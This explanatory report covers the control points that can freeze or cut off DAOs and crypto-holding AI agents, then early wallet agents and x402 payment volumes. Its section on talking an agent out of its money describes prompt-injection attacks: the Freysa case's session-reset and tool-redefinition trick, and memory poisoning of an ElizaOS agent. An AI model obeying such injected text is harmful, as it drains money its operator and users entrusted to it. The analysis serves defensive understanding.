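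Tether had frozen a total of $4.4 billion by April 2026, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). The Binance freeze raises that to about $6.2 billion, not counting anything Tether froze in between. Crypto.news reported that the compliance company AMLBot counted $109 million frozen by Circle at 372 addresses from 2023 to 2025. Adding the Binance freeze brings Circle's total to at least $930 million, nearly nine-tenths of which was frozen in one night.

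AMLBot found that Tether had frozen about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses over the same three years, 30 times as much as Circle. USDT is larger than Circle's coin, but by much less than 30 times. Most of the gap comes from the number of addresses, since Tether's average frozen balance was only about one and a half times Circle's. Circle acts mainly on orders from courts and regulators, while Tether works closely with American police and other agencies and often freezes tokens at their request.

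Both policies have drawn complaints. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that critics attacked Circle for not freezing money that hackers took from the trading platform Drift in April 2026. Tether's policy is harder on anyone it blocks by mistake. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a 2026 guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether blocked 4,858 addresses in twelve months and has unblocked only 3.6% of all the addresses it has ever blocked. The low figure could mean that Tether rarely makes mistakes, or that few owners manage to challenge them. Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen in 2025, so some owners could not have recovered the same tokens even if they won a challenge.

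### Upgrade keys and security councils

The last row of the table includes ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and has its own DAO. Nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can together change the network's core contracts without waiting for a vote of token holders. The council had first used this power to take a thief's ether six months earlier.

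On Saturday 18 April 2026, thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service for people who earn rewards on their ether. They kept 30,766 of the stolen ether, worth about $71 million, at an address on Arbitrum. Nine council members voted to freeze it, and the freeze took effect at 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on Monday 20 April, according to Parameter. (The council's own announcement gives the date as 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared an hour after midnight's approach, at 12:26 a.m. that day.)

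Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the method. Users can send instructions to Arbitrum through an "inbox" contract on Ethereum, which normally passes on the sender's true address. The council replaced this contract with a version that could name any address as the sender. It then sent an instruction that named the thief's address as the sender and moved the ether to an address that only a further Arbitrum governance decision can unlock. The council made the replacement, sent the instruction and restored the original contract in a single step, so no one else could use the altered version.

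Most replies on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council, but several asked what would stop it from doing the same in a less clear case. In his reply, Robby Greenfield supported the freeze and pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address the same way. He contrasted the freeze with the response at Aave, where the theft had also put loans at risk. He said Aave's voting process was too slow to adjust its lending terms in time, with about $8 billion exposed. A DAO that wants to react within hours has to trust a few people with broad powers, and Arbitrum had no published rules on when the council should use them.

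Taking the ether also made it possible for a court to restrict it, because once the DAO controlled the ether, there were people who could obey an order. An order would have had little effect while the thief had the key. Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for people with unpaid American judgments against North Korea, posted a restraining notice to "Arbitrum DAO" on its forum, with a federal court's permission. His clients argued that the ether was North Korean property because North Korean hackers had stolen it. Token holders voted, with 90.96% in favor, to release it to a fund for the theft's victims, but a court order of 1 May restricted the transfer, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). index.vn reported that the court later let the ether move to Aave without deciding who owned it.

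Holders of upgrade keys can change only the contracts those keys govern. Arbitrum's council had no control over the rest of the Kelp DAO money, which was on other networks. After the Binance theft, Aave used a narrower power to freeze the lending markets where the thief had been active.

### Validators

The validators who maintain a blockchain can refuse to process transactions from a particular address. How well this works depends on how many of them must refuse. On Ethereum, a transaction can go through if just one builder, who assembles transactions into blocks, is willing to include it, so refusals by other builders only delayed Tornado Cash's users. On Sui, a newer blockchain, a transaction needs approval from validators holding more than two-thirds of the stake, which is the tokens that holders have pledged to validators. If Sui had 100 validators with equal stakes, 34 of them could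 block a transaction by ignoring it.

Sui's validators used this power after a theft from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, on 22 May 2025. The thief took about $223 million and moved roughly $61 million of it to Ethereum before the validators stopped processing transactions from the two accounts involved, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The remaining $162 million was frozen. The validators only had to check which account had signed a transaction, so they avoided the flaw that stopped the 2016 plan to freeze The DAO's money.

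The freeze kept the money from the thief but did not return it to its owners. To return it, Cetus asked for a change to Sui's software, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, arranged a vote among validators. Voting opened on 27 May and could last up to seven days. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, and token holders who disagreed with their validator could move their tokens to another. The foundation left its own stake out of the count.

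To pass, the proposal needed more "yes" than "no" votes, and more than half of the total stake had to vote "yes" or "no". Just over a quarter of the stake could therefore have approved it, if nearly as much had voted against it and the rest had abstained. But validators with 90.9% of the stake voted in favor, and the vote ended early on 29 May, a week after the theft.

The new software allowed one address to act in place of the thief's two accounts, but only for two transactions specified in advance. These moved the money to a multisig wallet that required four of six keys to make a payment. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec each had two keys. Cetus was to propose payments and OtterSec was to check that they matched the published plan. The foundation would sign only if one of the others could not. Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million from its own reserves and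 a loan from the foundation.

Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compared the episode to the DAO fork, which also moved money without the account holder's signature. But Sui's validators had frozen the funds before the vote, so it decided only where the money would go.

Operators can also stop a whole network. The largest such case of 2026 involved Liquid, a separate network for moving bitcoin that runs alongside Bitcoin. In September someone made an unauthorized withdrawal of 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million. According to White's *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*, the network halted, and the machines that connect it to Bitcoin went offline so that the money could not easily leave. Blockstream, the company that develops Liquid, also asked exchanges to pause deposits and withdrawals of Liquid's bitcoin tokens. Whoever took the money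 left a message claiming to be a "whitehat", a security researcher who takes vulnerable funds to protect them. Blockstream was still trying to contact them on 6 September.

A smaller case shows how a halt can affect uninvolved users. Someone spent $20,200 on the governance tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had nearly ceased operating, and won a vote that gave them control of two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million. Neutron's operators paused it, and validators then paused Cosmos Hub, a larger network connected to it, for about 24 hours, which also locked out people with no connection to Neutron. According to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, the validators used the pause to move about 1.73 million of Cosmos Hub's ATOM tokens from the attacker's wallet to a multisig run by several validator companies. The attacker still kept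 $1.8 million.

Some blockchains are harder to halt than this. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other chains have had several. They also repeat a common criticism that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only". If an organization is meant to be hard to stop, the choice of blockchain therefore matters as much as its own code.

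### Websites, data providers and cloud hosts

Most people use a DAO's contracts through a website and a company that relays their requests to the blockchain. Either can block users immediately, as happened with Tornado Cash, without affecting the contracts.

Companies that supply data to an on-chain organization can disrupt its business without touching its money. Suppose a borrower has pledged ether worth $300 for a loan of $150, and the oracle that reports the price of ether to the lending contract stops working. If ether then loses half its value, the collateral is worth no more than the loan, but the contract still records it as worth $300 and does not sell it. A well-designed contract might refuse new loans when its prices are out of date, but that would also interrupt the business.

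Many of these services run on rented servers, so a cloud company can stop them all at once by closing accounts, or by accident. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that took Coinbase, Robinhood and several other crypto platforms offline within minutes. A similar outage in April affected a different group of platforms. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running through every cloud outage that year because their nodes are spread over many hosts and countries. Coinbase and Robinhood are ordinary companies, but many people depend on them to reach services that are supposed to have no central operator.

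An AI agent depends on its host more than a smart contract does. If a cloud company closes the account that hosts a DAO's website, the DAO can still collect votes and make payments on the blockchain. An agent whose hosting account is closed keeps the balance in its wallet but stops making decisions. Markets that rent out computing power from many independent owners also have points where someone can cut off an agent.

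### AI model providers and social media

Many agents rely on a language model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They send it questions over the internet and act on its replies. The company can cut off an agent by canceling the customer's access. The agent may still have money and a working server, but it cannot plan without the model.

Wu found in May 2026 that no blockchain financial protocol had disclosed heavy reliance on a single AI provider. Outsiders would struggle to detect undisclosed reliance until the provider failed. In late 2025, European regulators designated 19 technology companies as critical suppliers to the financial industry under the EU's digital resilience rules. Wu asks whether those rules should also cover model providers.

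A social media company can suspend an account within minutes, usually without a court order. Suspension does not affect anything on the blockchain, but an agent that finds its customers on a social network, or whose token is valuable mainly because people follow its posts, could lose much of its income. DAOs are less exposed if their members can meet on their own forum, though that forum also depends on a host.

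### Exchanges and courts

An organization that earns tokens will eventually have to pay someone in ordinary money, such as a landlord, an employee or a tax office. Exchanges sell tokens for money and pay it into bank accounts. They usually check their customers' identity, and they keep the private keys to the tokens that customers deposit. An exchange can therefore freeze a deposit by changing its own records, without a transaction on any blockchain. Poloniex did this to the rescuers' coins in 2016. After the Binance theft, Coinbase blocked transactions involving the compromised wallets.

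An exchange can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reported that Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals during security checks. A DAO with its savings there could not have withdrawn them to pay anyone. Novaknown adds that customers trading with borrowed money could not deposit more to support their positions, and some lost those positions. The theft also went through the exchange's withdrawal system. Binance initially found that the attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit withdrawals, without obtaining a private key.

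When no issuer can freeze the money, investigators mostly have to wait until it reaches an exchange. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said further recovery of the Binance money depended on finding it at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance also obtained a worldwide order from courts in Abu Dhabi. *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin* (Lyon, 2026) describes how the law firm Gibson Dunn, not knowing whom to serve, sent tiny payments carrying the notice to about 23,500 bitcoin addresses. Gibson Dunn called it the largest publicly known freezing order. Unlike a freeze by Tether, the order forbids people to move the money but does not stop the Bitcoin network from processing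 a transaction with a valid signature. It will probably mainly affect exchanges and other companies that might receive the coins, and that depends on whether courts where they operate will enforce an order from Abu Dhabi.

### What the controls miss

How much of a treasury can be frozen depends more on which tokens it holds than on how fast anyone reacts. About $2.4 billion of the Binance money was in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that could freeze them. Ripple could freeze its stablecoin but not the 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, that the thief also took, although XRP is the currency most closely associated with the company. In the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, nearly all of the $1.5 billion was in ether. Weeks later, companies had frozen about $43 million of it, or 3%, compared with 42% in the Binance case. Novaknown attributes the higher percentage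 in the Binance case to a larger share of tokens with an issuer, rather than to a better response.

People who can freeze tokens still have to act quickly. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026) reports that the security company Blockaid studied 60 attacks with combined losses of $1.18 billion and found that thieves moved the money in a median of 17 minutes. Victims recovered only 0.8% of the money. In the Binance case, Tether and Circle took nearly an hour to make their first large freezes, which was a fast response to a theft from the world's largest exchange. Arbitrum's council took four hours that night and about two days in April.

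Before an on-chain organization is frozen or cut off, somebody has to notice a problem and persuade the holder of a control point to act. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, counts the hour from when someone raised the alarm. Most of the freezes described here followed a theft with an obvious victim, and others followed a government request. Tether has no reason to look at the address of a DAO or an agent that pays its bills and harms nobody, or of one that causes harm nobody has traced to it.

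The controls also differ in what they can stop. In the table, "computing" includes smart contracts and the servers or models that an AI agent uses.

| Control point | Spending | Computing | Communication | Exchange into bank money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Yes, for its own token | No | No | Yes, for its own token |
| Upgrade key or security council | Yes, within the contracts it governs | Yes, within those contracts | No | Only by freezing tokens first |
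| Validators | Yes, on their own blockchain | Yes, for smart contracts on that blockchain | No | Only by freezing tokens or halting the network |
| Website or request service | Only for users who rely on it | No | Yes, with those users | No |
| Data provider | Only if payments depend on its data | Only for contracts that need its data | No | No |
| Cloud host | Only if the software that signs payments runs there | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, for websites and agents it hosts | Only for exchanges it hosts |
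| AI model provider | Only if the model decides on payments | Yes, for its own models | Only for messages its models write | No |
| Social media company | No | No | Yes, on its own network | No |
| Exchange | Yes, for tokens deposited there | No | No | Yes, for its own customers |

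## Who stood behind the first AI agents with crypto wallets?

Several crypto agents, meaning AI agents that can send transactions from a crypto wallet, became famous from 2024. Where the arrangements are known, people held the keys to these agents' wallets or could change their software, although the agents were famous for having grown rich or gone into business by themselves. A cloud host or a model company can cut off an AI agent, but the people who run it can usually also rewrite its instructions, replace its model and, in most cases, spend its money.

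### From a message to a payment

Suppose an operator sets up an agent that runs an account on X (formerly Twitter) and tips helpful followers in USDC. A follower posts a useful guide, and the agent sends her $20.

To make this payment, the software first collects the model's context, which is all the text the model will read before it responds. This includes the operator's instructions, the wallet's balance, notes from earlier conversations and the follower's post. The model then produces text, which is usually a reply to post on X but can also be a request to use a tool, written in a fixed format that gives the action, the recipient's address and the amount. The tool is an ordinary program that turns the request into a transaction. The software then signs the transaction with the private key and sends it to the network.

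So the model only proposes the payment and does not need to see the key. The other steps can still go wrong. The USDC contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so the tool has to turn 20 into 20,000,000. If the tool adds three extra zeros and the wallet has enough money, the follower gets $20,000. The nodes accept the payment because the signature is valid.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how agents work in ElizaOS, a widely used open-source framework for building them. Components called Providers supply the context, the model chooses among Actions, and Evaluators update the agent's memory afterwards. Payments and trading come from optional plugins, so some ElizaOS agents cannot send a transaction. The public can read the framework's code but not the list of plugins a particular operator has installed.

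Agents also differ in how much they do without human approval. *SoK* distinguishes four levels. An advisory agent makes recommendations, and people act on them. A supervised agent carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance. A delegated agent makes a wide range of transactions within set policies, and people review them from time to time. A fully autonomous agent manages money without approval of individual transactions, though people still set its goals and constraints.

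### Who can override the agent

The simplest place to keep the key is on the operator's server. The operator can then copy it and spend the money without the agent, and so can anyone who breaks into the server. If the model can read the key, a stranger may also be able to prompt it to output the key in a message.

Alternatively, a wallet company can guard the key and sign only the transactions that fit the operator's rules. If the rules allow $50 per payment and $200 per day, someone who tricks the agent can take at most $200 a day. The operator can change the rules, and the company can refuse to sign any transaction.

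In a multisig wallet, the agent can hold one of three keys while two people hold the others. Each payment needs two signatures, so the agent proposes a payment and one of the people approves it. The two people can also spend the money without the agent.

| Where the key is | Who can spend without the agent | Who can block the agent's payments | What someone who tricks the agent can take |
|---|---|---|---|
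| Operator's server | The operator, or an intruder | The operator | The whole balance |
| Wallet company with spending rules | Usually the operator | The operator and the company | Up to the limit, until somebody notices |
| Multisig with two of three keys held by people | The two people together | The two people, by refusing to sign | Nothing, unless one of the people also signs |

Some developers, including those of Spore.fun, have instead sealed keys in hardware that the operator is not supposed to be able to open.

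### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, built the agent that first drew wide attention to the idea of AI agents with crypto wallets. He further trained Meta's open model Llama on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. In mid-2024 he gave the resulting model an X account named Truth Terminal, where it posted crude jokes and musings about its own existence.

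The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began replying to the agent and offered it money. In its posts, the agent listed what it could use, including a better processor, $10,000–15,000 for further training, $20,000–30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth $50,000. Daily Dot reported that whoever controlled the wallet moved most of the money on through other wallets, and that it was unclear whether the agent used the wallet.

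In October 2024 a stranger created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after an obscene internet meme that Truth Terminal often posted about. According to The Information, the agent started promoting the token without prompting from Ayrey, and within ten days GOAT was worth more than $500 million. Pirate Wires puts its later peak at $1.3 billion. Fans and scammers then made thousands of other tokens and sent some to Truth Terminal's wallet, hoping for a mention. These gifts made the wallet worth millions, though the agent had not made a trade or sold a service.

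On 20 October a spelling mistake appeared in one of Truth Terminal's posts. Traders suspected a person was writing them and sold GOAT, cutting its value by more than $150 million, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter. He said Truth Terminal wrote all its own posts, but that he controlled its wallet and planned to transfer the wallet to a legal entity. He owned 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth about $490,000, and said he had not traded any.

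Ayrey influenced the posts without typing them. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among the branches of text the model produces and steers it toward the more novel ones. He later built a filter that reduced its exchanges about crypto, and he told Pirate Wires that he didn't let it tweet some things. The model could still have written every word, but an editor who chooses what to publish has a great deal of power over an account whose posts can move the price of a token.

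In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to manage the wallet and the project's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that he and a financial committee discussed what to do with the wallet and accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for some of its Fartcoin, another joke token. They completed the sale on 21 January and spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that the buyer had to agree not to sell in a way that would disturb the market, which Ayrey described as holding the tokens responsibly.

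Ayrey calls the foundation a short-term arrangement and wants Truth Terminal to become autonomous eventually. For now, people manage the money, as they would in a charity. Yu and colleagues recorded only $17,485 under the agent's management at the end of November 2025, although that figure may leave out some of the foundation's wallets.

### Agents with a token from the start

A stranger created Truth Terminal's token, but later projects issued their own. The best known, ai16z, began in October 2024 as a DAO whose name played on a16z, the nickname of Andreessen's firm. It sold a token to raise money for an agent that would trade on its own, and released the agent's software as the framework now called ElizaOS. In January 2025, the project also took the name ElizaOS to avoid confusion with the firm.

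On 9 January 2025, all ai16z tokens were worth a combined $2.7 billion. The treasury never held more than $23 million, so at the peak buyers were paying about $118 for each dollar the agent had to invest. The comparable figure for large lending and exchange protocols such as Aave and Uniswap is below one dollar.

The ai16z developers told Yu and colleagues that they wanted the agent to turn social media sentiment, blockchain data and private tips into trades, mainly in small joke tokens. They also said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and that their long-term goal was a marketplace where people supply the insight and agents act on it. One wallet gained $158.2 million from the token, while the median wallet lost $3.93. By the end of November 2025 the treasury was down to $138,957. The framework has probably mattered more than the fund, since developers elsewhere have built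 their own agents with it.

Virtuals Protocol turned the launch of such agents into a service. It runs on Base, a blockchain operated by the exchange company Coinbase. Each agent gets an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token with its own wallet address. Under the standard Virtuals uses, whoever owns the NFT normally controls that wallet, so selling the NFT can transfer control of the agent's wallet. The agent also gets an ordinary token for investors. A formula raises this token's price with each purchase until enough money has come in, and trading then moves to the exchange Uniswap.

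Buyers must first get Virtuals' own token, VIRTUAL, so the platform benefits from demand for any agent on it, even if that agent makes no money. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025.

The Virtuals team built Luna, a virtual performer and one of the first AI agents with a crypto wallet. In October 2024 the team launched a LUNA token and gave the agent a wallet, which Luna used to tip followers on X. The company also designed the character, wrote the software and ran the platform where people bought the token, although the publicity presented Luna as having her own money. The tips also advertised LUNA, since each one gave a follower a reason to care about the token's price.

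Most of these tokens lost nearly all their value. Yu and colleagues found that the combined value of agent tokens peaked in January 2025 and fell by 88–99% by mid-2025. BlockEden.xyz (2026), which sells blockchain services, put the total at about $2.92 billion in March 2026.

### What the 2026 study of 1,900 projects found

Yu and his co-authors, whose work is connected with the IC3 research initiative, tried to count how many such agents trade by themselves. They began with about 1,900 crypto projects that the data service CoinGecko had tagged as AI and that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025. They then added companies from a venture funding database. Most of these projects supplied infrastructure, such as computing power or data. They identified 1,035 that offered investment or trading on a blockchain and described themselves as using AI.

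*SoK* examines ten of these 1,035 more closely, favoring the largest of each type. Only three of the ten traded with pooled money: Eliza (the ai16z agent), Axelrod and Alpha Arena. Two put customers' money into passive strategies, such as lending it out for interest. The other five gave advice or simulated trades, so they count as advisory on *SoK*'s scale. The sample was not random, so the proportion may not hold for all 1,035.

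The researchers could not verify who was trading, even for the agents with public wallets. A blockchain records which key signed a transaction, but not whether a model or a person decided to make it. They therefore interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform made basic connections to other services, and that there were "not a ton" with advanced execution. This admission is more credible because the team had an interest in making its platform sound impressive. But it was a general impression rather than a count, so the study does not establish whether most agents were autonomous. Operators could provide better evidence by publishing signed logs that connect each decision to a trade.

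The researchers could measure money more directly. For 11 projects on the Solana blockchain, they tracked the daily token balance of every wallet. They treated an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale of the wallet's oldest tokens. Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and 100 more at $3, then sells 100 at $2. She has made $100 on the first batch. The second batch cost $300 and is now worth $200, a paper loss of $100, so she has broken even overall.

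By the end of February 2026, the 925,323 wallets in the study had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. About 62% had lost money and 28% had made a profit. The top 1% of the profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion, and total losses about $2.4 billion.

It is also concentrated in one project, as these figures for four of the 11 show.

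| Project | Wallets | Average result | Median result | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$14 | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$84 | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$38 | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$29.69 | 6.2% |

Multiplying the averages by the number of wallets shows that Aiccelerate's holders lost about $166 million, or 87% of the net total, though they made up about 1% of the wallets. The holders of Truth Terminal's and Zerebro's tokens each made a net profit as a group, but the median wallet did not make money on any of the 11 projects.

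The method cannot distinguish a purchase from a gift or a transfer, and this affects the largest figures. Someone who received free tokens near the peak and kept them appears to have made a large loss, although she paid nothing. Someone who moved tokens between two of her own wallets appears to have sold them and bought them again. The largest single loss, $96.8 million on Truth Terminal's token, may have arisen in this way. The total number of wallets is also the sum of the 11 projects' counts, so a wallet that held two of the tokens is counted twice.

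The agents' treasuries showed a combined profit of $34.3 million. The paper describes this as money the treasuries retain, but the calculation includes profits they had already taken, and the largest treasury was nearly empty by late 2025. The authors, who work for the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital and the blockchain developer Ava Labs, interpret their results as signs of a young market rather than a broken one. The numbers also fit a less hopeful reading, that the tokens were mostly bets on publicity and would have paid out much the same if the agents had never traded.

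### Talking an agent out of its money

An agent that reads messages from strangers is vulnerable to prompt injection, which older trading programs were not. A stranger can write a message that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it. This can happen because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the stranger's message as one stretch of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's part priority, but this does not always work.

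*SoK* explains why the later steps do not catch the mistake. It divides an agent into layers, such as reasoning, tools, custody of the key and settlement, and looks for attacks on one layer that do harm in another without setting off the second layer's defenses. Suppose a stranger persuades the tipping agent that she is owed $5,000. The tool builds a correct transaction, the software signs it with the right key, and the nodes confirm the signature. Every check passes because none tests whether the payment is a good idea. A bank might reverse the payment, but on a blockchain it is normally final. The survey identifies 12 such attack paths, although it rates the evidence for some of them as thin.

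Freysa, a game that began in November 2024, showed this weakness. Its developers gave an agent control over a prize fund and instructed it never to pay the money out. Anyone could pay to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money. The fee started at $10 and rose with each attempt to about $450, and most of the fees went into the prize.

The first 481 attempts failed. In the 482nd, a player told the model that a new session had started and that earlier instructions no longer applied. The player then redefined the agent's two tools, claiming that the one for approving a transfer was for *incoming* money, and offered to donate $100. The model used that tool to accept the donation, and the contract paid the player the whole prize, about $47,000.

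The player got Freysa to pay out by changing how the model interpreted the tool's purpose. He never argued that it should break its rule, and it apparently still followed the rule when it paid. The rule was only text in the model's context. A smart contract that refused all payments would have been safe, but it would have made the game impossible. The developers wrote the rules, ran the model and took a share of the fees, so the agent's independence was limited to deciding whether to pay. They later turned to agents with keys sealed in hardware.

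Researchers at Princeton University showed in 2025 that they could plant a false instruction in the memory of an ElizaOS agent. When a different user later made an ordinary transfer request, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address, even though the harmful text was no longer in the conversation.

AIXBT's loss shows that an attacker may not need to fool the model either. AIXBT is an agent on Virtuals that posts market commentary on X, and its token had 421,080 holders in November 2025. In March 2025 the agent sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker. Marino and Juels, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, call this a command injection attack, which suggests that somebody tricked the agent with words. But AIXBT's developer said at the time that the attacker had broken into the dashboard used to control the agent and queued instructions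 there.

If he was right, the agent worked as designed, carrying out commands from whoever controlled it. A spending limit on the wallet might have helped, but a model better at resisting strangers would not have. The developer then moved the agent to new servers and replaced its keys, which also shows that he was in charge. AIXBT had $3,393 under management at the end of November 2025, a tiny amount for an agent with so many investors.

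Lobstar Wilde lost more through a mistake. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the model either controls the private key directly or has permission to sign. In February 2026 it sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of an intended $100 tip, according to Marino and Juels. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) values what seems to be the same payment at $250,000. The figures may differ because joke tokens can change price within minutes, and a large holding is rarely worth its listed price because selling it drives the price down. Finder concludes that the user is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

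With a limit of $100 per payment, the same mistake would have cost $100. Such limits work against both errors and manipulation because they do not depend on the model's judgment. But somebody has to set the limit, and usually that person can also lower it to zero. An operator who wants to protect an agent's money therefore has a good reason to keep control of the agent. The operator could instead write the limit into a contract that nobody can change, but then the agent could not make a larger payment even when it had a good reason to.

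### A company in an agent's name

In 2026, news reports said an agent called Manfred had filed its own company papers. Maxwell had imagined programs like StorJ doing the same. A current AI agent can fill in a web form and pay the fee, and an office that accepts online filings may not know that the filer isn't a person.

Filing the company's papers does not make Manfred its owner, because whoever files for an LLC need not be one of its members. A lawyer's assistant, for example, can file for a client without owning any of the company. To get a federal tax number, the company generally has to name a human as its responsible party, and a Wyoming DAO company must also keep a human in control.

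## How much do AI agents buy and sell with crypto?

The best-known early crypto agents made their money from tokens rather than from selling goods or services. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a standard protocol that lets agents and other software pay in stablecoins for a data lookup, a web page or the use of an AI model without opening an account with the seller. Analysts have counted well over 100 million x402 payments, but the sums are tiny, and AI agents probably made only a small share of the payments.

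### One purchase through x402

The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered codes that web servers use in their replies. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a 1997 web standard reserved the code for a future payment system, but it then went unused for more than twenty years.

Suppose an agent that plans deliveries needs a weather forecast, and a company sells forecasts for 2 cents each. The agent's software requests one from the company's server. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The software then signs an authorization to move 0.02 USDC from the agent's wallet to that address, and repeats the request with the authorization attached.

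A facilitator, usually an outside company, then checks the authorization, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. It cannot change the amount or the recipient, because the signature covers both. The USDC contract moves the 2 cents, and the server sends the forecast. The blockchain records the payment but not the delivery. If the server sends nothing, the agent cannot ask a card company for a refund.

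A few companies are involved in most of these purchases. Coinbase runs the Base blockchain, sells wallets for agents and created x402, according to a report that the crypto trading firm Keyrock made with Coinbase and two other companies. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that one facilitator handled 64% of the payments on Base. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) calculated that 99.6% of the money was in USDC, so Circle could freeze nearly all of it. Since July 2026 x402 has had its own foundation, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

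### Two counts of the same traffic

TRM Labs and Chainalysis, which both trace cryptocurrency for companies and governments, published counts of x402 payments about five weeks apart.

| | TRM Labs, September 2026 | Chainalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Networks** | Base, Solana and Polygon | Base |
| **Payments** | 198.9 million | More than 138 million |
| **Sign of an AI agent** | The payer's pattern of spending | Use of x402 |
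| **Main finding** | Agents made 0.6–7.5% of likely purchases, by value | Payments by agents are growing steeply |

TRM's payments were worth $52.7 million in total, so the average was

$52.7 million ÷ 198.9 million = about 26 cents.

Most payments were smaller than that average. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports Chainalysis's finding that more than 87% were below 10 cents. A few large payments can greatly raise the average. For example, 99 payments of 1 cent and one of $25 also average 26 cents.

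Hodge first tried to separate purchases from other transfers. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total. But a simple script that buys the same data every night leaves the same kind of record as an AI agent, so he then applied two tests to the payers.

Under the looser test, a payer counted as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Under the stricter test, the payer also had to keep this up for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or about $1.9 million, under the looser test and 0.6%, or about $154,000, under the stricter one. Hodge also estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is much closer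 to the stricter result.

Either percentage could be too low or too high. An agent that bought the same 2-cent forecast every morning would fail both tests, as Hodge acknowledges, while a script that bought from several sellers at different prices might pass. Still, even if the true share were ten times the looser estimate, agents would account for less than half of the $52.7 million.

Chainalysis took the simpler approach of studying x402, because Coinbase had designed the protocol for agents, and treating the payments as agents' spending. This is bound to count some ordinary scripts as agents. Chainalysis also found that the median delay between a new wallet's first deposit and first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year earlier. Grigera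 Naón takes this as a sign that developers are paying for continuing work and not just experiments, but an operator who automatically refilled hundreds of his own wallets would produce the same pattern.

The two totals differ mainly because TRM included more networks. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, and 49.5 million on Solana. The total is 186.2 million payments worth $53.2 million, close to TRM's figures. Different dates and lists of facilitators probably explain most of the remaining difference. So TRM and Chainalysis roughly agree on the amount of traffic, but disagree about how much of it to attribute to agents.

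Other definitions change the total far more. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found only 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives about $15 million after adjustments. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites Keyrock's figure of $73 million for the year to April 2026. The data company Bitquery found $2.59 billion in August 2026, nearly 50 times TRM's total for more than a year. Its count included exchange deposits and transfers between blockchains, which can use the same kind of signed authorization. The Arbitrum network accounted for 90% of that money but 1.9% of the payments.

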